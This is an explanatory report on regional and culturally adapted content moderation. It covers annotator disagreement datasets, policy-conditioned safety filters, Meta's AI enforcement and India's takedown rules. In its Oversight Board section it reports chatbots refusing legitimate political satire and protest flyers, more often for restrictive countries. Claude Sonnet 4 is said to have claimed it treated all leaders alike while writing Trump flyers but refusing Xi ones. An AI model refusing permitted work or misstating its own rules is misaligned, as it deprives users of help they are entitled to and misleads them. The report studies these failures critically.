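Lee and colleagues tested whether a single model can learn several countries' judgments. In the first version of their CREHate paper, they compared separate classifiers for each of the five countries with shared models that predicted all five countries' labels. One type of shared model had a final layer for each country. Another received each post with a tag in front naming the country.

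Lee and colleagues report that tags improved results by "up to 8.2%". This was a gain of 8.2 points in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, and it was the largest among 35 combinations of seven language models and five countries. The average gain from tags was only 2.6 points, and seven combinations got worse. Separate final layers were more reliable, with an average gain of 3.4 points and four slight declines.

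Even these averages don't show that the models learned cultural differences. A shared model learned from all five countries' labels, while each separate classifier had only one country's, so the shared model might have done better just because it had more data. To check, the researchers would have needed another model trained on all the labels without country information. The test set also had only about 240 posts, so a single score could easily shift by three points by chance.

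The labels themselves may hide disagreement within countries. Lee and colleagues asked annotators to consider how people of their nationality would think about each post. A Singaporean who disagreed with most other Singaporeans might therefore have given the answer they expected from the majority.

In the later version of the paper, the researchers tested whether a language model could make country-specific predictions without training on local labels. They asked GPT-4 whether each post was hateful, then asked again with a country named in the prompt. Its answers matched Singaporean labels 74.7% of the time when no country was named and 73.3% when the prompt named Singapore. Naming a country was therefore not an adequate replacement for collecting labels from people there, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

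### Contested posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about fixing disagreement after annotation. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about roughly half of the posts. In 43% of the contested test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

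The researchers trained three versions of BERT and describe all three as interventions, although the first used ordinary majority labels. The second learned from the distribution of labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a final answer.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Average confidence in wrong answers about "hateful or offensive" posts |
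|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Distribution of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on contested posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution must start with how researchers collect labels. They recommend rating harm on a graduated scale and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target, with fair pay and mental health support.

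But "accuracy" here means agreement with the majority label. A model that correctly predicted the dissenting annotator's view would get no credit for it, so accuracy is a poor test of whether a filter can represent disagreement. Averaging the 106 outputs also reduces them to a single answer, as the researchers acknowledge. They couldn't test jury learning because HateXplain doesn't record annotators' demographics.

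The drop in accuracy may also come more from the labels than from the models. When three people split two to one, a new panel of three might easily reach the opposite verdict. If there are only two possible labels and, before anyone votes, every level of support for a label is equally likely, a new panel would repeat a unanimous verdict 86% of the time and a two-to-one verdict only 63% of the time. This 23-point gap is about the same as the first model's 22-point gap. One could hardly expect a model to predict the majority label much more reliably than another human panel would.

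Some of the disagreement seems to come from different standards rather than careless reading. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led them to choose a label. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both.

The models that kept individual labels were less confident in their mistakes. This could help a platform decide which posts to send to human reviewers, as long as the models remain confident about posts people agree on. The researchers did not report that comparison.

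### Deliberation about the Tigray war

Annotators' first answers are not always their considered views. *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a 2025 CHI conference paper by Nuredin Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute, examines how experts resolve disagreements. Seven experts, including journalists and activists, judged posts about the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's northern Tigray region. They labelled 340 posts from X over four months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms "failed to adequately moderate genocidal content" during Tigray war*.

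The experts used a rulebook based on X's own policies but initially disagreed in 71% of cases. Ali writes in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that five rounds of deliberation reduced this to 40%. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) quotes the paper's finding that 51% of majority-vote labels differed from those the experts reached by deliberation. If that figure covers all the labels, and the unanimous ones stayed the same, deliberation changed about seven in ten of the contested labels.

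One reason for such changes is that experts can share knowledge. Ali gives the example of "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Other Ethiopians and Eritreans may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party, or for Tigrayans in general. A platform may allow attacks on a party but not on an ethnic group. Two experts who agree on what a platform should remove could therefore label a post differently because one of them knew only one meaning.

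A filter trained on the distribution of annotators' first labels would treat a misunderstanding of a post as a difference of opinion. Keeping every label preserves mistakes along with minority views, and the labels alone don't show which is which. To help tell them apart, annotators could first say what they think a post means, or discuss a sample of posts and label them again.

Iyer reports that during deliberation one annotator sometimes persuaded all the others, and the most persuasive person is not necessarily right. Majority voting has a bias too. Former moderators told the researchers that their employer settled disagreements by vote, and that the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right.

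Seven people spending four months on 340 posts can't produce a training set of 100,000. Deliberation is more practical for test sets and for the examples in a rulebook. Even then, developers will have to deal with disagreement that remains, as it did in 40% of the Tigray cases.

Disagreement is also common among native speakers in ordinary labelling. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five native speakers of Amharic, another Ethiopian language, labelled each of about 8,300 tweets. All five agreed on only 39% of them. When two labels tied with two votes each, the researchers gave priority to "hate", then to "offensive", which made the dataset stricter.

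### Reclaimed slurs and missing context

Members of a targeted group often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so giving the group a seat on the panel doesn't determine what the juror will say. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed avoided reclaimed use of a common anti-gay slur because they saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. If the only requirement for the seat were an "LGBTQIA+ juror", that person and a cisgender gay man would be interchangeable.

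Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective API's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report each post, both if its author belonged to the targeted group and if the author did not. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' judgments if the author was not Black (an average gap of 0.14) than if the author was Black (0.42).

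Training on more labels can't fully solve this problem. Suppose 10% of annotators would report a post if its author were Black, and 70% would report it if the author were anyone else. A filter that receives only the text must give the post the same score in both cases, and any score will be far from at least one of these figures. The filter could estimate the author's race, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

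### Sparse labels, stereotypes and privacy

Few datasets have enough labels to estimate *p*(*g*, *x*) well from votes alone. If two of three people in a group find a post unsafe, and every share was equally likely beforehand, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 93% (a 95% interval). If 40 of 60 people do, the interval narrows to 54–77%.

A model can compensate for a shortage of labels by learning from similar posts and similar annotators. Gordon and colleagues warn that it may rely too much on this data and erase what is distinctive about a small group. Their model's error rates were similar across the large racial and political groups they examined, but it was trained on labels from thousands of annotators. Their system also does not form a panel from a group with too few people, and instead prompts the developer to collect more data.

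The same research shows why a filter shouldn't assume that people think like their demographic group. When Gordon and colleagues removed data about individual annotators and kept only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the conventional model. Most of the improvement had come from learning how particular people rate comments. In the earlier example, following the reader's group would show the post to everyone in group E, although 40% of them would object. Letting readers rate a few posts or choose their own settings would probably work better than guessing from their nationality or religion.

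However, learning about individuals adds to the privacy risk of keeping detailed records. Gordon and colleagues' interface lets developers see each juror's recorded background and all their ratings. The dataset includes race, gender, age, education, politics and the importance of religion. Removing names may not protect someone with an unusual combination of these. For example, only 54 annotators in the test set were Hispanic, male and conservative. A leak could reveal what an identifiable person thinks about religion or homosexuality. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding individual records and reporting results only for groups above a minimum size. Readers face a similar risk if a platform must record their ethnicity or religion to decide what to show them.

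### When a group's objection should count

Even a perfect estimate of *p*(*g*, *x*) would not show what a platform should do, because a group's greater sensitivity does not by itself justify a different policy, as Davani and colleagues cautioned in the D3CODE paper. If 80% of group F objects to a post, they might object because it insults them or because it shows two men getting married.

Blocking whatever any group objects to would give the most easily offended group a veto. If eight groups each objected to a random 10% of posts, independently of one another, the rule would block 57% of all posts. Blocking only what the reader's own group objects to would limit the effect on other groups, but it would hide the wedding photograph from gay people in group F. A company could avoid this by counting objections only from people whom a post attacks, or by protecting some kinds of speech regardless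 of the vote. Either way, it would need a written rule about which objections count before it used the filter's predictions.

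## Whether written rules can replace crowd labels

A company that needs a written rule about which objections count could use a policy-conditioned filter, which applies written rules directly instead of predicting how annotators would vote. In tests, the supplied rule clearly affects these filters' decisions, but when it differs from a general idea of harm, they often apply the general idea instead.

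### From policy to verdict

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It takes up to three inputs: a user's message (which may include an image), a chatbot's reply, and a policy written in ordinary language. A platform could submit a post as the message and leave out the reply. The filter rates the message and the reply separately as safe or unsafe, and can list the parts of the policy they violate. It can answer immediately or first write a short explanation that applies the policy to the content.

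If nobody supplies a policy, the model uses NVIDIA's default list of 24 categories, including profanity and "Immoral/Unethical" content.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy along with the content and reasons before giving a verdict. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) explain in *CourtGuard* that developers can give the model a new definition of harm without retraining it.

SingGuard, a filter from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, follows a more explicit procedure. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, trained it to check the rules one at a time and cite evidence when deciding whether the content breaks each one. Content that breaks any rule is unsafe. The model should call content safe only after checking every rule, and it should allow anything that no rule covers, even if it is harmful by another standard.

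Suppose a user posts "Fresh khat with friends, best part of my week." TikTok's moderators said they allowed posts about khat in Kenya but not in Tanzania. A company with a similar approach might write these two policies:

| | Policy for Kenya | Policy for Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | "Do not offer khat for sale." Not broken, because the post offers nothing | "Do not offer khat for sale." Not broken, for the same reason |
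| Second rule | "Do not encourage children to use khat." Not broken, because the post doesn't address children | "Do not praise the use of khat." Broken, because the post calls it the best part of the week |
| Verdict | Safe | Unsafe |

The filter interprets the post in the same way both times, and only the rule changes the result.

Reasoning through every rule is slow. SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per item with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds without it. A hybrid mode gives a quick first answer and continues to the reasoning only if the model's confidence in that answer is too low. If the first answer is "unsafe", the confidence is:

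P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

This mode averaged 0.67 seconds and was almost as accurate as full reasoning on items with changed rules. In a separate comparison on a single graphics processor, gpt-oss-safeguard took 13.3 seconds per item and Llama Guard 3 took 0.1. A platform with billions of posts would probably save full reasoning for difficult cases.

### Where human judgment remains

Before a filter can apply any policy, it has to learn what words mean and what breaking a rule looks like. NVIDIA started with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model trained on text in over 140 languages. The model first learns from that text what people consider insulting or obscene. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that models acting as judges can drift back to the underlying model's general morality instead of applying a particular customer's rules.

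NVIDIA then trained the model on labelled examples. In-house annotators judged combinations of images, English prompts and chatbot replies, and the company translated the examples into other languages. One annotator labelled each example. A quality check sent doubtful labels back to the same person, and a final audit sampled 10% of the work. Each label therefore relies on one person's judgment instead of a majority vote. Singh and colleagues caution that such labels can reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds. The filter might then block too much from some communities and miss harm expressed in less common dialects.

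Other examples taught the model to follow policies by pairing a policy with a verdict in fields such as healthcare, finance and education. A filter can learn the general skill from these examples, but it gets little practice with norms that differ between regions.

Ant Group used language models for most of its labelling. When several models classified an unlabelled or difficult item, the developers kept it only if the classifications matched. The resulting safe and unsafe labels matched human ones more than 90% of the time on an internal test set. However, discarding the other items probably removes many of the borderline cases where norms matter most.

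The developers also showed SingGuard the same content under different policies to teach it that the right answer depends on the rule. They widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, then changed the label to match. Further training rewarded the verdict the model gave after its reasoning, but did not directly reinforce its first word, "safe" or "unsafe". Reinforcing that word might have taught the model to use its reasoning to justify a hasty first answer.

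Vague words such as "degrading" still leave room for judgment after this training, so people can interpret the same written rule differently. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked five annotators to apply three written rules to 200 texts. On average, two annotators agreed on 70% of the texts under a rule on offensive wording, 71% under a rule on the author's intent, and 83% under a rule on dangerous instructions. The sample contained many difficult cases, which may have lowered agreement, but all five annotators had a background in language technology research, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

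Finally, nobody can measure a filter's accuracy without labels. A company that wants to know whether its filter applies "degrading" sensibly in Tamil still has to ask Tamil speakers. Testing requires far fewer labeled posts than training, because a random sample of 1,000 is enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. The company could therefore afford to have many people judge each post.

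### Tests in which the rule changes

A model could ignore a written rule and still score well on an ordinary safety benchmark, because most content that breaks a safety rule is also harmful by the model's own standard. Cases where two rules require opposite verdicts on the same text are a better test of whether the model follows the rule it is given.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in a September 2026 study. Their wording rule prohibited prominent offensive language but exempted mild, joking or quoted uses. Their intent rule prohibited text whose author supported harm, and their instruction rule prohibited text containing methods that someone could copy. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intent rule but not the instruction rule, because it asks for a method without providing one, but Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

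Existing datasets did not label texts separately for each rule, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to score every text from 0 to 10 on six features, without showing it the rules. They then calculated the labels. A text broke the intent rule if:

harmful theme > 3, endorsement > 3, and endorsement − neutrality > 2

It broke the instruction rule if:

harmful theme > 3, and either procedural steps > 4 or copyable detail > 4

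The question about murder might score 9 for harmful theme, 6 for endorsement, 1 for neutrality, and 0 for steps and detail. It would then break only the intent rule.

Four models judged texts from four datasets under one rule at a time. For texts where the intent and instruction rules required different verdicts, the table shows how often the models got both right. A model that gave the same verdict under both rules would score 0%, and random guessing would score 25%.

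| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

On ToxicChat, all four models did worse than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often make a single judgment about harmful intent and usable instructions instead of judging each separately. The models were better at separating the wording rule from the instruction rule, scoring from 30% to 86%.

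Wrong labels could explain some of these failures. In the check on 200 texts, the majority of the five annotators agreed with 84% of the intent labels and 98% of the instruction labels. If the errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 82% of texts, and a perfect model would get that score. The actual results were far lower, although the check combined all four datasets and the ToxicChat labels may have been worse. The researchers also kept the rules fairly general, as real policies often are, and acknowledge that clearer instructions might help. The models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

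The models also tended not to apply exemptions. On Civil Comments, they applied the wording rule correctly to only 57% to 63% of texts, mainly because they flagged texts that the rule allowed. A filter may therefore keep removing quoted or reclaimed slurs even after a platform exempts them.

Bai and colleagues tested changes to the rules more directly, with 2,000 items in four equal groups. Each item was either harmful or harmless by SingGuard's default standard, and the supplied policy either had a new rule prohibiting it or had no rule covering it. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for SingGuard with full reasoning and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

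| Item by the default standard | Supplied policy | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Prohibits it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmful | Does not cover it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Harmless | Does not cover it | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Harmless | Prohibits it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Both models flagged the harmless items more often when a rule prohibited them. SingGuard flagged 57.0% of the items when a rule prohibited them and 8.4% when none did, a difference of about 49 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference was about 32 points. Training a model to follow policies can therefore increase the effect of a written rule.

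But SingGuard still missed 43% of the newly prohibited items and blocked 28% of those that the rules no longer prohibited. If it performed similarly with regional rules, it would miss many caste insults after a country banned them, and still block many photographs of customary nudity after a country allowed them. The actual rates could be quite different, because this test did not focus on regional norms. The same team built both the filter and the test, and used language models to write and check the rules.

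NVIDIA's filter has had mixed results with custom policies. In five scenarios, each with its own policy, its F1 score ranged from 0.72 for a game developer to 1.00 for a language-learning service. The scenario closest to a regional standard was an Arab book publisher, where it scored 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Written reasoning raised the filter's score for the game developer from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score for film production from 0.86 to 0.73.

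Models can adapt easily to a new rule when it matches what they learned in training. In CourtGuard, a system by Suleymanov and colleagues, two models generate opposing arguments about whether content breaks a policy, and a third gives the verdict. After the researchers replaced its safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. But much vandalism is recognisable without Wikipedia's policy, so this result doesn't show what happens when a rule conflicts with the standard a model has learned.

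### Rules in other languages

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested policy-following beyond English. They collected 17 official documents about AI from 13 jurisdictions, including laws, draft laws and guidelines. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and language models wrote questions and chatbot replies in the same language. This produced about 51,000 items in 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French counted separately.

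The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each item. The model caught 94% of the simple questions that broke a rule, but also flagged 27% of those that didn't. When the questions sounded like professional or official enquiries, it caught 72% and flagged almost no acceptable ones. The researchers had designed the rule-breaking chatbot replies to be borderline, and the model caught only 44% of them.

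Zhao and colleagues' filter, BabelGuard-7B, did better, partly because it had trained on questions about the same rules. Its F1 score on simple questions was 0.97 with the rule and 0.95 without it. The filter had therefore learned most of this standard from labelled examples, like a conventional filter. The written rule helped more with chatbot replies, raising the score from 0.54 to 0.66.

A better test of whether the filter follows policy used rules it had not seen. The researchers left 10% of the rules out of the first stage of training, then tested the filter on items about those rules. Supplying the missing rule raised its average F1 score from 0.61 to 0.75 and reduced false positives. The filter could use a new rule, but it scored lower than the finished version, which averaged 0.84 across all the rules.

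BabelGuard's F1 scores hardly varied by language, ranging from 0.95 to 0.99 on simple questions and from 0.62 to 0.68 on replies. This is encouraging for languages such as Arabic, Korean and Turkish, but the test did not include Burmese, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua. Each item also came with a rule from its own jurisdiction, so the results don't show whether a filter would reverse its verdict on the same post under another country's rule.

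Five language models labeled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. They then recruited speakers of each language to apply the same rules to a sample. Individual speakers' judgments matched the labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for chatbot replies. The filters' low scores on replies may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about what the rules mean.

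None of these experiments kept the written rule fixed while changing where the training labels came from. They show that filters can respond to a new rule, but not how much the labellers' origins still influence the verdict.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta is moving enforcement to AI on a much larger scale. The systems it announced in March 2026 are meant to extend coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online. Meta did not explain how the new systems use the Community Standards, so the systems may not work like the filters described above.

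Meta's early published results mostly covered scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. The systems stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Most countries object to scams, so the systems' success against them is weak evidence of how well they would handle hate speech, nudity or political criticism, where local standards differ more. Meta said people would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make high-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

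The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, responded within days. They warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish test results across cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits and independent review.

The change then seemed to accelerate. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for certain types of content by the end of the year.

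In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the move had gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts their complaints that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Some "skeleton teams" had lost half their staff. One employee said that users with complicated cases now had a much harder time reaching anyone who could help, even if they knew someone at the company.

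bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group may simply have heard about more cases, and some of the takedowns may have happened before the March announcement. The increase therefore doesn't show that the new systems were responsible.

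Meta denied enforcing its rules according to politics. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that users could appeal.

### What Meta's averages leave out

Meta and its employees could both be right, because the average error rate can fall while the rate in some languages rises. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, while the AI makes mistakes on 7.5% of posts in the languages that account for 90% of the work and 19.5% in the rest. The AI's overall error rate is 0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 19.5% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of the smaller languages would see almost twice as many mistakes as before. Meta's statement included no results by language or region, and the employees did not provide error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether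 this has happened.

In the human comparison, some Tamil posts went to moderators who could read only machine translations. A system that understands Tamil should easily beat them, but it could still make many more mistakes than a fluent reviewer would. The averages also don't show how much of the improvement came from scams and how much from hate speech.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a mistake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. Meta does not say where these reviewers live or which dialects they know. If they misread a Palestinian idiom as a threat, the test would count the same misreading by a system as correct. If they understood a post and removed it by properly applying a rule that local people reject, the test would also count the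 system's removal of it as correct. This comparison can reveal language failures if the reviewers know the language well, but it can't detect a mismatch with local norms.

Meeting the Board's request for results across cultures would address part of this. Meta could have local people fluent in each language apply the Community Standards to a random sample of posts in that language. It could then publish how often its systems removed allowed posts and missed violations. To find where the standards differ from local norms, it could also ask the same people whether they personally thought each post should stay online.

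## Whether regional adaptation serves users or governments

People use "local norms" to mean what local people think of a post, what the law requires, or what the government wants. These may differ, so who gains from an adapted filter depends on which one it follows.

### Public opinion, law and government wishes

India's youth protests show how the three can diverge. In May 2026, the chief justice referred to unemployed young people as "cockroaches", and a satirical Instagram page called the Cockroach Janta Party grew out of the backlash. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that the page now has 24.8 million followers, more than any political party in India. On 10 October, the group led a protest in Delhi. The same day, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology asked Meta to review its recommendation algorithms so that users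 would not see too much of "a single or limited set of narratives". The next day, Instagram restricted access in India to a video of a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her. The video had more than 11 million views.

Followers and views don't measure majority opinion, but a representative panel of Indian raters might well have found nothing harmful in the video. Building a filter based on Indian law would require knowing which provision the video broke, and Meta's notices to users rarely explain this. A filter based on the government's wishes could restrict more than the law does, because a request to change recommendations also affects legal posts.

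Minorities can do well or badly whether "local norms" means majority opinion, the law or the government's wishes. A filter that follows majority opinion protects them only as far as the majority cares about them. The law may protect them better. India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act makes it a crime to abuse a member of these groups by caste name in public view, even if most people nearby see nothing wrong with it. But in countries that criminalise homosexuality, a filter that follows the opinion of a tolerant public would often treat gay users better than one that follows the law. Government wishes are the least predictable. Officials may quickly report abuse of a minority whose support they need, and ignore abuse of one they consider disloyal.

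### The Oversight Board's chatbot test

A government's restrictions may affect a chatbot's answers even when nobody has adapted the chatbot to that country. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results in July. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian address to learn how the models treated users outside the countries concerned.

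The study covered five places that punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, ten models were to be asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each of four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government in general. With five repetitions, the plan totaled 4,000 requests.

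The chatbots refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, so the raw odds of a refusal were about 3.2 times as high for the restrictive places. The Board's statistical model, which accounts for differences between the chatbots, places and targets, gives a ratio of 8.6 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide partly because the sample included only ten places.

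Other requests produced no such gap. The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. They refused to justify violence or depict it in satire 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

Answers that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting a government if it was permissive. But they were also more likely to state that there were no good reasons to join a protest if the government was restrictive. Of the 232 answers advising against protests under restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 answers about permissive places. The advice against protesting may therefore reflect caution about the user's safety rather than sympathy for the government, although the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

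The Board could not determine what caused the refusals. Possible causes include patterns in the training text, later training in how to behave, and deliberate restrictions. The Board also stresses that it used few prompts and that models change often. The researchers tested the underlying models through developer interfaces with the cloud providers' additional filters off, so consumer chatbots may behave differently.

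Restrictive laws don't explain the whole pattern. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five requested flyers criticising Turkey's President Erdogan. The models may have learned that some subjects are sensitive without learning anything specific about the law. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick requested, so training a language model doesn't inevitably lead to refusals like these.

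Users would find the pattern hard to notice. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would not write a flyer about Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump. Someone who asked only about Xi would think the model treated all leaders alike.

The results are worrying because they affect people whom the restrictions don't legally cover. A group in Brisbane planning a protest about Saudi Arabia may get less help from a chatbot than one planning a protest about Chile, although both protests are legal in Australia. The Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries with criminal defamation laws. If chatbots learned to apply the most restrictive of these laws everywhere, users would lose far more than they would from a restriction limited to one country.

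### TikTok's regional rules

TikTok's moderators know that the company adapts its rules to different countries. The rules differ on matters such as nudity, violence and animal cruelty, and Elswah found that the company also divides the Middle East and North Africa into three sub-regions. One moderator of Arabic content had to estimate how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. The moderators found the different policies so confusing that they wrote their own list of interpretations for new recruits, which means that part of the regional standard came from them in practice.

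Regional rules can also be stricter than the law. In 2019, the *Guardian* reported on leaked TikTok guidelines for Turkey that banned both depictions of same-sex couples kissing or holding hands and content supporting gay rights. Homosexuality is legal in Turkey. TikTok said it no longer used the guidelines.

The leaked guidelines don't show whether TikTok was trying to follow Turkish public opinion or to avoid trouble with the government. The effect on a gay user in Istanbul would have been the same either way. Because the guidelines were secret, that user could not have known the rule existed or argued that it went beyond Turkish law.

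Such rules can also work against people who want to change local customs, as Elswah and colleagues warned. TikTok could remove a woman's video protesting a dress code under a rule it introduced out of respect for local culture.

### Meta's restrictions under local law

Meta still handles local law separately from its Community Standards. When a government reports a post, the company first checks it against those standards. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it everywhere. If it breaks only local law, Meta may hide it in that country, as Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* explains. However, Meta removes advertisements and Marketplace listings worldwide even if they break only local law, according to its *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. Meta's *Global restrictions* says the company strongly opposes demands to apply one country's law to other countries.

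The latest figures cover January to June 2026. The table takes them from *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Zahra H, 2026), which draws on Meta's disclosures. It also includes the Indonesian total for late 2025 from Meta's *Indonesia*.

| Facebook and Instagram items restricted under local law | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 27.8 million | 27.1 million |
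| Indonesia | Over 27 million | 20.6 million |
| India | 41,400 | 5.44 million |
| All countries except Indonesia | Under 0.8 million | 6.5 million |

The worldwide number of restrictions hardly changed, but the number outside Indonesia rose at least eightfold, and India accounted for most of that increase. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* compares India's 5.44 million restrictions with 28,000 in the first half of 2025.

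These totals are a poor measure of political censorship. In late 2025, the vast majority of the Indonesian items concerned gambling, and Meta restricted them automatically because the law required it. Only about 24,000, or about one in 1,100, followed reports from the communications ministry. The totals also count a political video with millions of viewers the same as an online casino advertisement that nobody saw.

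### India's three-hour rule

India's increase followed changes to its Information Technology Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a government takedown order, down from 36. They must also automatically block identical copies of content they have had to remove. A company that ignores an order risks losing its safe harbour, which protects it from lawsuits and prosecution over what users post.

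Authorities send requests through the government's Sahyog portal. Iyer cites reports that Meta has connected its systems to the portal and processes requests without any employee reviewing them. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that a government fact-checking unit called such claims misleading. However, Meta says most of its restrictions in India reflected automated compliance requirements rather than a matching rise in individual orders.

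It is harder to tell whether the protests caused a surge in restrictions. Meta's latest figures can't confirm or refute one because they end in June, before the protest on 20 July. Instagram temporarily blocked the Cockroach Janta Party's account in India after that protest. The better evidence is a list of cases from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, which by mid-October had documented more than 200 protest-related posts that platforms had taken down. A list of reported cases can't show how many others there were.

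Estimates of the number of requests also differ. Iyer gives nearly 200,000 orders between March and July, while Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) gives nearly 300,000. In its defence, the fact-checking unit said that Meta's Indian users produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds and it was reasonable to expect one of them to be unlawful. One request every 68 seconds would come to about 194,000 over the five months, close to Iyer's figure.

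That is about 1,270 requests a day. Even if all of them went to Meta and a lawyer spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 80 eight-hour shifts a day. The requests would not arrive evenly, and each might list several posts, but a company of Meta's size could afford to have people review most of them. This estimate does not cover automatic blocking of identical copies, where one order can affect thousands of posts.

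The content ranges from online gaming and harassment of women to posts that allegedly threaten India's sovereignty. Some of it is ordinary political argument. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* describes two AI-generated videos from the opposition Congress party that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Meta said the videos did not break its rules, but blocked them in India after notices from the Delhi police. Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* reports that other opposition posts carried a notice that Meta's automated systems had restricted them under the IT Rules.

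Restrictions also protected politicians before the rules changed. Meta's *India* reports that the company blocked over 22,000 items in the second half of 2025 in response to court orders about AI-generated content depicting local politicians. These made up more than half of the items it blocked in India during that period. Some may have been harmful fakes and others satire, but the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

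The fact-checking unit said that states had sent about 82% of the requests. In Goa, the police filed a one-page complaint accusing an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers of "defaming" the state's chief minister and others, but the complaint didn't identify any posts. The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content* reports that Indian users can no longer see the account.

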